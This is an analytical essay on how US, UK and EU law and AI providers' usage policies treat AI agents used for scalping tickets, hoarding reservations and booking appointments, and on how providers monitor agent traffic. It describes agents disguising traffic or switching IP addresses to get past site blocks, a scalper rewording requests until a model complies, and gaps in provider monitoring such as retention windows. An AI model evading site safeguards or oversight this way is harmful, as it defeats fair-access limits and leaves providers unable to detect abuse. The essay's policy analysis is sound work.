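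At the Taylor Swift and Metallica concerts, the average account stayed within the limit. Many of these purchases would have looked lawful individually, because the violation came from one company controlling all the accounts. At the Springsteen concert, the average account exceeded the limit, so checking each account separately should have caught some of the purchases.

The Elite Events order forbids the owners to use multiple accounts, internet addresses or multi-session browsers to get past ticket limits, or to pay with a card in anyone else's name. Those bans would still apply if the owners bought tickets through AI agents, which could replace the hired workers but not the accounts and cards.

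### Could the supplier of a tool be liable?

None of the defendants in these three cases is an outside company that only supplied a browser, a proxy service or virtual cards. This may be because the Act covers people who circumvent ticket sellers' controls and people who sell the resulting tickets, but has no clause about supplying the tools. Congress had included such a clause in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans circumventing the technical locks on copyrighted works and separately bans trafficking in tools designed mainly for that purpose.

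There are small hints that people who make bots could also be liable. The BOTS Act's research exception protects people who "create or use" software, which would be odd if creating software could never violate the Act. Russell also listed the people who write bots' code as a possible source of harm. But the exception may only have been a precaution, and Russell was deciding a case about a broker. A court would need much more than this to hold the maker of a general-purpose model liable for what a customer did with it.

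A company that runs the agent itself faces more legal risk. If a ticket site blocks a provider's hosted agent and the agent changes its IP address to continue, the FTC could argue that the provider is a "person" who circumvented the block. The provider would reply that the customer did it, using the agent as a tool. This question has not come up in any of the FTC's broker cases.

The FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, in September 2025. The case is the closest test of how far liability reaches beyond brokers. The plaintiffs allege that Ticketmaster knowingly let brokers exceed artists' ticket limits and earned fees on the resale. According to the complaint, a senior executive wrote in an internal email that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy". An internal review allegedly found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held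 246,407 tickets. The FTC also alleges that in 2021 Ticketmaster decided not to use an outside service to verify buyers' identities because it would be "too effective".

Ticketmaster also supplied brokers with TradeDesk, software that gathers the tickets from a broker's many accounts into one display, which makes them easier to resell. The FTC alleges that Ticketmaster broke the law by selling the tickets, not by supplying the software. It uses TradeDesk mainly as evidence that Ticketmaster knew which brokers were over the limit and could have stopped them.

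Much therefore depends on what counts as selling. Ticketmaster argued in its motion to dismiss that a resale platform does not sell tickets, because a seller must own or possess the ticket and transfer the rights to it. The FTC responded in its brief that Ticketmaster takes the buyer's money, is the only company named in the transaction, can change the price, and cancels the original ticket and issues a new one. It also said that Ticketmaster had publicly urged it to enforce the same provision against other resale platforms.

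Very little of this describes a model provider. A provider can control an agent and, with enough monitoring, might know about the circumvention, but under the Act neither matters unless the provider also sells or offers to sell the ticket. Even a purchase completed inside a chatbot may not make the provider a seller. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) notes that under a standard developed by OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, the merchant remains the merchant of record. A provider would face much more risk under the FTC's theory if it opened its own ticket resale market.

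The defendants argue that the FTC is using the Act against the ticket issuers Congress wrote it to protect from scalpers, as Houghton (2026) reports in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*. A site that sets no limits cannot violate the Act, because there is nothing to circumvent, so holding sites liable when scalpers get past their limits would encourage sites to remove the limits. This worry is reasonable for a company that tries hard to stop scalpers and fails, but it is a weaker answer to an allegation that the company could identify the brokers and chose to profit from them. Ticketmaster reports that it has spent more than $1 billion on countering scalping since 2010 and blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025.

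The judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2026, which gives the FTC's lawyers access to the companies' records, according to Houghton (2026), in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*. According to Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, the companies filed an amended answer with twelve defenses on October 29, and the FTC and the states asked the judge on November 19 to strike ten of them. The FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028 and Live Nation has proposed one in October 2028, so a verdict on this theory is at least sixteen months away.

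The FTC could also act without relying on the BOTS Act, because it still has its general power over unfair business practices. It has used that power against a software company before. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against a website that created and delivered checks for its users without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. The company had reason to know that many users were committing fraud, and it helped cause the harm by delivering the checks. A provider would resemble Neovi more closely if it kept running agents for a broker after learning about the broker's fake accounts than if it sold general access to a model and knew nothing about the tickets.

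### The bill to strengthen the Act

Blackburn and Luján have proposed an amendment, S. 196. It would also make it a violation to "use or cause to be used" an application that automates ticket purchases through circumvention, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's report on the bill, *Mitigating Automated Internet Networks for Event Ticketing Act* (2025). The bill would still allow automated buying that doesn't involve circumvention, although the report's cost estimate describes the bill as a ban on using automated software to buy tickets.

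The phrase "cause to be used" would clearly cover a reseller who tells an agent to get past a queue. The FTC might try to apply it to a provider too, but offering a general tool does not normally count as causing a particular use of it. The clearest new duties would fall on ticket sites, which would have to maintain security measures, improve them after foreseeable failures, and report circumvention to the FTC within 30 days of discovering it. Sites that tolerate brokers currently have no such duty to report them.

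The committee approved the bill by voice vote in April 2025 and published its report that September, which put the bill on the Senate's calendar. An identical bill had gone to a House committee. Either bill will lapse unless it passes both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Tables, appointments and consumer goods

New York restricts the sale of restaurant reservations more than federal law does. Its Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which took effect in February 2025, forbids third-party services from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's reservations without the restaurant's written agreement. Florida and Illinois passed similar laws in 2025, and the Illinois law took effect in January 2026.

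These laws target the marketplaces that list reservations rather than the software that books them. A reseller who books fifty tables in New York has no lawful place to list them without the restaurants' agreement, which removes most of the profit. But the laws don't apply to a diner whose agent holds five tables for one evening and cancels four, because the diner isn't selling anything. Restaurants have to rely on deposits, cancellation fees or their own booking terms instead.

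The United States has no counterpart to the BOTS Act for campsites, driving tests or consular appointments, and an agent that books one in its user's own name is usually subject only to the rules of the office or park. Those rules can be strict. In November 2025, for example, the British government announced that, to stop resale, only learner drivers themselves would be able to book their driving tests. Customers take a greater legal risk when they use false identities, because inventing applicants on a government form can be a crime whether a person or an agent fills it in.

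Buying consumer goods in bulk, such as game consoles and trainers, is generally legal in the United States. The Stopping Grinch Bots Act, versions of which were introduced in Congress in 2018, 2019 and 2021, would have extended rules like those in the BOTS Act to retail products, but none passed. Shops can cancel orders that break their purchase limits, and many states have laws against raising prices sharply in an emergency, but neither makes it illegal to buy forty consoles in November and resell them in December.

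### Britain and the European Union

Since July 2018, British law has made it a crime to use software to buy more event tickets than the seller allows, if the aim is financial gain. Since May 2022, European Union member states have had to apply a ban on traders reselling event tickets to consumers if the traders got them by using automated means to get round a purchase limit or another rule of sale.

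The British offence and the European ban both depend on automation, unlike the BOTS Act as Russell interprets it. Hired workers who type in every order by hand could therefore violate the BOTS Act but not the other two. If they handed the job to AI agents, all three would apply. Workers who order by hand can still face other charges if they use false identities. In 2020 an English court jailed two touts for fraud after they had used many identities, as well as bots, to buy tickets for resale.

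A cap on resale prices applies however the seller got the ticket. Ireland has banned resale above face value for many large events since 2021, while France forbids habitual resale without the organiser's permission. In November 2025 the British government announced plans to ban resale for more than the original cost and to stop people reselling more tickets than they were entitled to buy. The plans require legislation, and until it takes effect, a tout in Britain who bought tickets lawfully can generally charge whatever buyers will pay. Football is the main exception, because unauthorised resale of tickets to most professional matches is already a crime.

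### Agents that a site has not let in

Many site owners don't want agents, even when nothing is scarce. If a site's terms forbid agents, a customer who uses one may be breaching a contract, and the owner can close the account. It would be more serious if the agent also broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the American anti-hacking law. The CFAA makes it a crime, and in some cases grounds for a lawsuit, to intentionally access a computer without authorization.

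Amazon has tested this against the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026) dates their public dispute to November 2025. In March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon. The court followed a 2016 case in which Power Ventures, a rival that Facebook had told to stay out, needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users whose accounts it entered. Because Amazon had withdrawn its permission, the shoppers' consent was not enough.

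On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lifted the order. As Wu explains, the judges concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Comet runs on the user's machine. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions to the assistant, but its servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges also held that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

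Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court rejected Amazon's latest attempt on September 10, and the August ruling stands.

In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the judges were deciding whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify a preliminary order, on the evidence about one product. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore overstates the result in concluding that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The judges left open whether a provider's control over an agent could count as access in another case. Many hosted agents run their browser on the provider's computers, which do communicate with the site directly. Their providers cannot safely assume that the ruling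 protects them.

In the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s online Digest, Wu proposes that courts ask whose task the agent is carrying out rather than where the browser is running. He thinks location is the wrong test partly because agents are increasingly moving to providers' servers. If the task is the user's, he says, courts should presume that the provider shares the user's authorization. The site could rebut that presumption by showing that the provider had used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for an unrelated project.

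Wu gives three reasons. First, the law of agency already treats a program as the instrument of the person who uses it, and lets people delegate tasks to others within limits. Second, the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a police officer who was entitled to search a database did not violate the CFAA by searching it for an improper purpose. Wu sees a ban on a particular tool as a similar restriction on how people use access they already have. Third, the CFAA is a criminal law, so people should be able to tell in advance what it forbids. The Ninth Circuit warned that under Amazon's reading, shoppers themselves might face charges for helping the agent.

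The hardest part of Wu's argument concerns disguised traffic. Amazon put up technical blocks against the assistant, and Perplexity allegedly disguised its traffic to get past them. Wu replies that the blocks were aimed at the shopper's choice of software, while the shopper's own login remained valid. In his view, writing a contract term in code does not make it a security gate. But *Van Buren* left open which kinds of limits count as gates, and a site may have a good reason to treat a person and a program differently even when both use the same password. Wu would leave such disputes mostly to contract law, technical blocks and account closures. He points out that nothing in the record suggests Amazon has closed the account of anyone who used the assistant.

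His test would not separate scalpers from other customers. An agent that faithfully buys tickets for a reseller is running its user's errand, just as a parent's agent is, so the provider would get the same presumption. This is a reason not to expect the CFAA to stop scalping, but it does not make scalping lawful. A disguise that might be acceptable under the CFAA could still violate the BOTS Act if an agent uses it to buy concert tickets by getting past a block meant to protect the queue or the purchase limit.

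The table covers the United States unless it names another place.

| Use | Status | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent buys event tickets within the limit, without getting past any block | Legal | The site can still enforce its own terms |
| A customer uses many accounts to exceed a posted and enforced ticket limit | Illegal | The venue must hold more than 200 people |
| A customer does the same with software, for profit, in Britain | Illegal | The offence requires software and a profit motive |
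| A reseller knowingly sells tickets that somebody else got through circumvention | Illegal | "Should have known" is enough |
| A resale platform lets brokers sell such tickets | Disputed | FTC v. Live Nation; trial expected in 2028 |
| A provider supplies a general model that a broker uses to beat limits | Probably legal | The BOTS Act has no clause on tools; the FTC's power over unfair practices is a risk |
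| A provider's hosted agent gets past a ticket site's block | Disputed | Whether the provider or the customer circumvents |
| An agent on the user's own computer shops on a site that has barred it | Disputed; probably no CFAA violation by the provider in the Ninth Circuit | Amazon v. Perplexity; contract claims remain |
| A hosted agent does the same from the provider's computers | Disputed | The Ninth Circuit left the question open |
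| A service sells restaurant reservations without the restaurant's agreement | Illegal in New York, Florida and Illinois | The laws apply to the service, not to the diner |
| A diner books several tables and cancels most of them | Legal | The restaurant's deposits and terms |
| An agent claims a campsite or public appointment in its user's own name | Usually legal | The booking rules |
| An operator claims public appointments under invented names | Often illegal | Laws on fraud and false statements |
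| A reseller buys consumer goods in bulk | Generally legal | The shop's limits; state laws on emergency prices |

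## What do providers' rules say now?

The main providers all forbid illegal uses, such as breaking the BOTS Act, but their rules differ on conduct that breaks only a website's terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbids some of that conduct in general language. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, mostly leaves it to the customer and the website. Neither company mentions scalping in its usage policy, so whether a particular use is allowed depends on clauses written for other problems.

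### The clauses that could apply

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, forbid customers to use its services for "illicit activities, goods, or services". OpenAI doesn't define "illicit", which can mean either against the law or merely against the rules. But the "Illegal Activities" section of OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) covers only use that violates the law. So "illicit" probably means illegal here, and the ban probably doesn't cover a reseller who breaks only a ticket site's terms.

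OpenAI also bars spam, deceit, impersonation and breaching other people's systems. Another clause forbids interfering with people's ability to get an education or access critical services. That comes close to describing an operator who books clinic appointments in bulk, but OpenAI doesn't explain which services are critical. Hospital appointments surely count and campsites surely don't, but it's unclear whether driving tests do.

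OpenAI has widened its clause on high-stakes automation. The 2025 guidance for ChatGPT agent told users not to make "automated decisions" in sensitive domains without human involvement. The current policy also covers actions, transactions and submissions, in areas that include migration and essential government services. The earlier wording applied mainly to offices that let a model reject applications, but the new wording may also apply to applicants. If an agent books a visa appointment while its user is asleep, the user may now be breaking OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents the change as a clarification and has no examples about bookings.

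The ChatGPT agent guidance also forbids users from automating stock trading and from bypassing rate limits and other restrictions "on our services". The rule on bypassing restrictions covers only OpenAI's own services, so a customer who gets past a ticket site's limits does not break it.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for what their agents do and buy. OpenAI warns customers that third parties' terms may apply to a purchase, but doesn't promise to enforce those terms. Customers must also have permission to use any account or payment card they supply, which would rule out a broker's use of stolen accounts but perhaps not of accounts bought from willing strangers.

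Anthropic's *Usage Policy* goes further and forbids "actions or behaviors that circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. A technical limit on tickets per account is clearly a guardrail, and the word "terms" extends the clause to written rules that no software enforces.

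The meaning of "circumventing" a term is less clear. It usually means defeating the term's purpose while appearing to comply, rather than simply doing what the term forbids. If Anthropic means any breach, its customers can't use Claude to shop on a site whose terms ban agents. Anthropic's policy would then give Amazon the kind of ban that the Ninth Circuit refused to order against Perplexity. The clause appears in a list of "fraudulent, abusive, or predatory practices", next to scams and forged documents, which suggests that Anthropic had in mind something more serious than ordering groceries with a banned agent. But the text doesn't limit the clause to serious cases.

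Other parts of the policy ban bypassing authentication systems without permission and acquiring "illicitly acquired goods". Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* adds examples. Customers may not use agents to create or manage multiple accounts "to evade detection or circumvent platform safeguards", to spam government services, or to disrupt a service by overwhelming its servers. The first example closely resembles the allegations against Key Investment Group, the Maryland broker with 13,000 accounts. Anthropic calls the examples illustrations, and its *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced the help page, says the page does not replace the policy.

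### Five requests

Suppose that five customers come to each company with a task for an agent.

The first is a fan who wants two tickets in her own name from a site that allows four. OpenAI has no objection, and its service terms give a restaurant reservation as an example of something customers might request through a connected app. Anthropic has no objection either, unless the ticket site's terms ban agents and Anthropic reads its own clause strictly. If the site asks buyers to tick a box confirming that they are not a robot, an agent that ticks it arguably breaks OpenAI's 2025 guidance, which forbids concealing the role of AI in a task, even though the buyer is human. The fan can avoid the problem by ticking the box herself.

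Suppose a broker wants to use 200 accounts on the same site to buy up to 800 tickets. For an American arena show with an enforced ticket limit, this is illegal, and both Anthropic and OpenAI forbid it. If the broker instead uses 20 of the accounts to buy 80 of the 150 seats at a comedy club, the BOTS Act doesn't apply because the venue is too small. Anthropic's policy still applies, because the broker is getting round a guardrail. Under OpenAI's policy, the answer depends on whether the broker is deceiving the club. Deception is fairly clear if the account names are invented, but harder to show if 20 employees have lent their real accounts, although the club still believes it is selling to 20 separate customers.

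The third customer runs a service that books restaurant tables and sells the reservations. In New York this is illegal without the restaurant's written agreement, so both companies forbid it there. If the restaurant has agreed, neither company has a reason to object. OpenAI has no clause on resale, so in a state without such a law it would need evidence of deceit, such as bookings under made-up names. Anthropic could rely on a booking platform's terms if they prohibit resale. But if the service used the agent only to book the tables and sold them through an ordinary website, Anthropic would have to argue that a booking within the platform's limits is a circumvention because the customer plans to resell it.

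A learner driver asks an agent to check for cancelled driving tests every minute and book the first one in her name. Few people would call her agent's 1,440 checks a day spamming a government service, but 10,000 such agents would make 14.4 million. Anthropic's example of spamming gives no number of checks. Under OpenAI's policy, if a driving test is an essential government service, the learner may have to review the booking before the agent submits it, and somebody else may take the slot in the meantime. She could approve a list of dates in advance, but the policy doesn't specify whether that counts as human review. Anthropic's rules on human review are unlikely to affect her, because they cover advice to people and decisions about them, and exclude tasks that carry out a decision someone has already made.

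The last customer is a firm that entertains clients. It books fifty tables for every Friday and cancels forty that afternoon. The restaurants allow free cancellation, so the firm breaks neither the law nor the restaurants' terms. Neither provider has a clause that clearly applies. One could call the bookings deceitful, since a restaurant assumes that anyone who books intends to come, but the firm does intend to use some of the tables and may not know which. If the cancelled tables stay empty, this could easily be the most wasteful of the five requests. If the firm held clinic appointments in the same way, OpenAI could invoke its clause on critical services.

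| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A fan buys two tickets | Allowed | Allowed, unless the site's terms ban agents and "circumvent" covers any breach |
| A broker uses 200 accounts at an American arena | Forbidden as illegal | Forbidden as illegal, and as circumvention |
| The broker uses 20 accounts at a 150-seat club | Depends on deceit | Forbidden as circumvention |
| A service resells tables in New York without agreement | Forbidden as illegal | Forbidden as illegal |
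| The service does so where no law forbids it | Depends on deceit | Depends on the booking platform's terms |
| A learner's agent watches for cancelled tests and books one | Allowed, but may need human review | Allowed, unless the site's terms forbid it |
| A firm holds fifty tables and cancels forty | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

The wording works best where a legislature or a website has already set a rule, and it barely distinguishes wasteful uses from useful ones. Anthropic's clause covers more of these cases because it adopts the website's rules, including mistaken ones, such as terms that ban agents only to keep customers looking at advertisements.

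Other large providers' rules followed a similar pattern in early 2025. Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI banned illegal activity, fraud, spam, and abusing or interfering with other companies' services. A ticket site could reasonably complain of interference if bots held seats and never paid for them. Microsoft's code of conduct for enterprise AI services required human oversight of applications that could seriously affect someone's legal position, finances or opportunities in life, a condition that buying concert tickets would rarely meet. xAI, which develops Grok, asked users in a short policy to obey the law and avoid harming people.

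Some open-weight models come with no such rules. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that sets conditions on copying and attribution but not on use. All five customers could run a Qwen3 agent without breaching the licence. The broker would still be breaking the law, but no provider would have a contract to enforce.

### Lawful conduct that providers already restrict

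Providers already forbid some lawful uses, so a rule against lawful scalping would have precedents. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty, political campaigning, lobbying and real-money gambling, all of which are legal in many places. Anthropic forbids sexually explicit content and the submission of AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution".

Academic dishonesty is the closest of these to queue jumping. A student who hands in an essay written by a model normally breaks the school's rules, not the law. If the school ranks its students or limits its top grades, the student also gains at the expense of honest classmates. In this case, both companies support another institution's rules for handing out something scarce. OpenAI puts its ban under the heading "Empower people" and says people should be able to make decisions about their lives and communities. This is a better reason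 for restricting election interference than for restricting essays, and OpenAI does not explain how it applies to essays. Anthropic's wording is a more useful template for rules on bookings, because it leaves each school to decide what to permit.

Anthropic's rule on politics shows the risk of drafting too broadly. The company used to ban all lobbying and campaign content because it did not know how such content would affect democratic processes. In August 2025, it reported that users had found the ban an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing. It narrowed the rule to uses that are deceptive or disruptive, or that target voters. A ban on all automated ticket buying would probably have the same problem, because it would stop fans as well as brokers from using agents.

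Both companies also restrict automated decisions about people, even where no law requires them to. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a model's recommendation before a customer uses it to reject a tenant, rank job applicants or set priority on a medical waiting list. The affected person must also know that AI was involved. Anthropic says such uses can affect someone's health, legal rights, livelihood or access to essential services. By that standard, losing a concert seat is a minor harm, though losing a visa appointment may not be. The rule covers the official who decides a person's immigration status, but not the reseller who took that person's appointment.

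OpenAI is stricter with merchants than with shoppers. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026), which set conditions for selling through its shopping services, exclude alcohol, dietary supplements, pepper spray and many other lawful goods. Some of the exclusions follow restrictions common among payment networks. Cruise tickets are excluded because buyers too often get their banks to reverse the payment. The list of exclusions doesn't mention concert tickets or restaurant reservations. Merchants may not sell items "without clear provenance", which could give OpenAI grounds to remove a reseller who can't show where the tickets came from. These rules don't apply to a customer who sends an agent to buy tickets on another website.

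### From app review to monitoring

The changelog at the end of OpenAI's usage policies shows that the company once tried to learn what customers were building before they launched it. In 2021 it set requirements case by case, and that February it clarified that it did not allow apps that generated tweets or Instagram posts. It reorganised the rules around "App Review" in March 2022.

OpenAI dropped this system in two steps. On October 25, 2022, it began letting developers launch apps without waiting for approval, as long as they had submitted them and followed the policies. On November 9, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring developers to register apps and said it would watch for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods".

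Under app review, the developer of a service for reselling restaurant tables would have had to describe it to OpenAI or lie about it. Since it ended review, OpenAI has had to infer a customer's purpose mostly from their requests, which is much harder when they look like an ordinary diner's. But review also delayed harmless products, and it would have been difficult to sustain for the number of developers who now build on these models.

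OpenAI brought back some approval requirements in November 2026. A company must now get permission before giving third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but it does not need permission merely because its application uses a model to power its own features. A business that passed raw model access on to hundreds of unnamed developers would therefore need approval, but not the small software firm in the earlier example, whose shopping assistant bought forty seats for a reseller.

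The new rule could still help against scalping. Resellers hide their customers from OpenAI, and OpenAI could approve only resellers that check who their customers are, though the policy doesn't mention this condition. The same update tightened the language on using OpenAI's models to train competing ones, so the company was probably more concerned about copying than scalping. Anthropic similarly bans reselling access to Claude through unauthorized means.

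### How the model itself should behave

A usage policy is an agreement with the customer, who can lose access for breaking it. Providers also train their models to behave in certain ways, so an agent might refuse a task even if nobody at the company looks at the account. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing the behaviour they want from their models.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, in what the company calls a chain of command. Customers cannot override rules at the highest or "root" level, which include rules against violating laws. Below that, the model should follow the developer's instructions and then the user's, except in listed categories of harm. A broker's request to get around an enforced ticket limit would conflict with a root rule, provided that the model identified it as illegal, but a request to resell restaurant reservations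 where resale is legal would not.

The ranking also affects what an agent should do when it reads "four tickets per person" on a web page. In the 2025 version, text from websites has no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives it some. This rule is meant to stop criminals from hijacking an agent by hiding commands in a page. The notice about the limit is therefore information the agent can use to work out that the customer is asking for something illegal, not an order it has to obey.

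OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces the October 29, 2026 revision, which reorganises the Model Spec around five values. It explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Two of the values concern other people. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the people affected and following relevant social norms. An agent that followed this guidance well should at least notice, for example, that if it holds fifty restaurant tables, forty may go unused.

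In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The root level now puts more emphasis on not violating applicable laws. But the principle that the model should control the side effects of its actions has moved from the root level to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. The firm with fifty tables could apparently tell the agent to go ahead, unless some other rule prevented it. Mowshowitz regretted the move, although it may have changed little in practice. He also noticed a new rule that the model should not get round restrictions by delegating the forbidden part. If a developer limited each subscriber to one account per ticket site, an agent could not get past it by giving each account to a different helper agent.

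OpenAI has a principled reason for not wanting agents to refuse lawful errands. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey by what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a strong argument against an agent refusing a reseller because it considers resale economically wasteful, but a weaker one against a specific published rule on, say, bulk claims of public appointments, because customers could read that rule in advance and object to it.

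Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude that mostly explains the reasons for good conduct, with a few firm rules for the most dangerous cases. The constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want without violating the safety codes that protect other people. When a request could hurt third parties, Claude should consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether it would happen anyway. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

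These considerations conflict for most kinds of scalping. The harm to each fan is small, but the number of fans may be large, and a broker who is refused can usually use a script instead. Claude might reasonably decline to hold clinic appointments for resale but agree to watch for a cancelled campsite. Its response to the firm with fifty tables is harder to predict, and two differently worded requests might get different answers. That would frustrate a customer with a lawful business, and a scalper could keep rewording the request until one version worked.

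None of these documents includes a figure for how often agents refuse scalping tasks, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Researchers could measure refusals with a simple experiment. They could build a mock ticket site with a four-ticket limit, ask each provider's agent to buy from it with one account, then ten, then 200, and record when the agent refused. They could repeat the test with restaurant tables and clinic appointments to find out whether the agents respond to the law, the site's rules or the likely harm.

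### What other intermediaries have done

Search engines, app stores and cloud hosts faced versions of this problem before AI providers did. In 2018 Google began to require ticket resellers to get certified before advertising on its search engine, and to disclose that they were resellers and that their prices might be above face value. In July 2019 it suspended Viagogo's ads for breaking its rules. Google tried to make sure that buyers knew whom they were buying from, but it did not ban resale, which was legal in most places where the ads appeared. This approach helps fans avoid a bad deal, but it doesn't help those who lost the original sale to a bot.

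In 2014 an app called MonkeyParking let drivers in San Francisco auction the street parking spaces they were about to leave. The city attorney ordered the company to stop, because local law prohibited selling public parking, and asked Apple to remove the app from its store. The company suspended its service in the city that summer. Because the sales were already illegal, the case is a precedent for platforms helping to enforce the law, but not for setting stricter rules than the law does.

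Apple also has a general rule similar to Anthropic's clause. An app that uses or makes money from another company's service must have permission under that service's terms, and the developer must show proof if Apple asks. Amazon Web Services, which rents out servers that bots can run on, has a narrower acceptable use policy. The policy, adopted in 2021, prohibits illegal activity and attacks on the security or availability of other systems, but has no clause on ticket bots or on breaking another site's terms.

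Apple's demand for proof would work better for businesses than for individual customers. A provider could ask a company that sells restaurant reservations for its written agreements with the restaurants, but it can't expect a fan to produce a letter from the ticket site before her agent buys two seats.

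## Can a provider tell a scalper from an honest customer?

A provider can recognise some kinds of scalping fairly well, such as one customer logging in to a ticket site under forty names. It usually can't tell whether a single purchase is for use or resale. Sometimes it has almost nothing to examine because the booking doesn't go through its systems.

### What passes through the provider's systems

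A provider sees the most when it hosts the agent itself, because it runs the browser and knows the subscriber. But it can't see what the customer does without the agent. A reseller who buys four tickets through a hosted agent and lists them on StubHub by hand looks to the provider like someone going to a concert with three friends.

When a software firm builds a model into its product through the API, the provider receives only the text and screenshots the product sends. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer's application carries out every click and keystroke in an environment the developer controls.

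By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the output of classifiers, which are models that label content as acceptable or suspicious. If a firm books fifty tables every Friday and cancels forty, the logs would show this four or five times. But if a broker buys tickets for one tour in March and another in June, the March logs would be deleted before the June purchase.

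Many businesses rent models from a cloud company instead. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others through its Bedrock service. Until June 2026, whatever customers sent to a model on Bedrock stayed inside AWS, where the model provider could not see it. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers using Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days.

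Under a different arrangement, since described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself stores all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, its own staff may review what the classifiers flag, and it doesn't share the stored material with model providers. AWS would therefore have to do any search for scalpers among these customers. For most of OpenAI's models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, so if forty purchases each look ordinary, there is no stored traffic in which anyone could later find the pattern.

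Some business customers have a zero-retention contract, under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. The provider can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives. But OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its checks for these customers had judged each interaction separately, while some risks become visible only across several interactions.

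Anthropic and OpenAI at first responded differently to this problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for business users of its strongest models with OpenAI's plan to retain no data itself. Under OpenAI's plan, automated systems would look for patterns in records that the customer stores or encrypts. OpenAI would learn only the type and severity of an alert, but could still act against a customer on that basis.

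Anthropic then announced something similar in September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, and the alerts go to their own staff, who decide what to do. This suits a bank worried about stolen passwords, but it is unlikely to stop a ticket broker from scalping, because the alerts would go to the broker.

Also, these systems are built to detect other dangers. Anthropic says its monitoring looks for threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials. The 30-day rule in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies only to models with unusually strong capabilities, and a less capable model can fill in a booking form.

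If the customer only asks a model to write a script, the provider has just that request to go on. Code that creates hundreds of accounts on a ticket site is suspicious in itself, but a program that fills in a restaurant's booking form could be for a reseller, a diner or the restaurant's own web developer.

An open-weight model on the customer's own computer sends nothing to its developer. If the customer rents a computer or a hosted copy of the model, the hosting company could monitor the traffic but may have no policy of doing so. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from its rule on keeping flagged traffic.

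### From one session to many accounts

A provider that has records can start with a session, meaning one task from the customer's instruction to the agent's last click. A classifier estimates how likely the session is to break a particular rule. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers built from Claude models, several of which can run at once, each checking for a different kind of harm. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company combines classifiers and reasoning models with blocklists, user reports and human review.

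Classifiers work best when customers state their purpose. An instruction to buy the maximum number of tickets to every show where resale prices exceed face value leaves little doubt that the customer is a scalper. The provider's main advantage over the ticket site in detecting scalpers is that it receives these instructions and the site doesn't.

Most customers don't explain themselves, so the provider has to look at what they do over time. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic did this in early 2025 for customers who let Claude operate a computer. Their example is a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with worthless clicks. A request to click one button could come from a click farm or from a developer testing a website, and nobody can tell which from that request alone.

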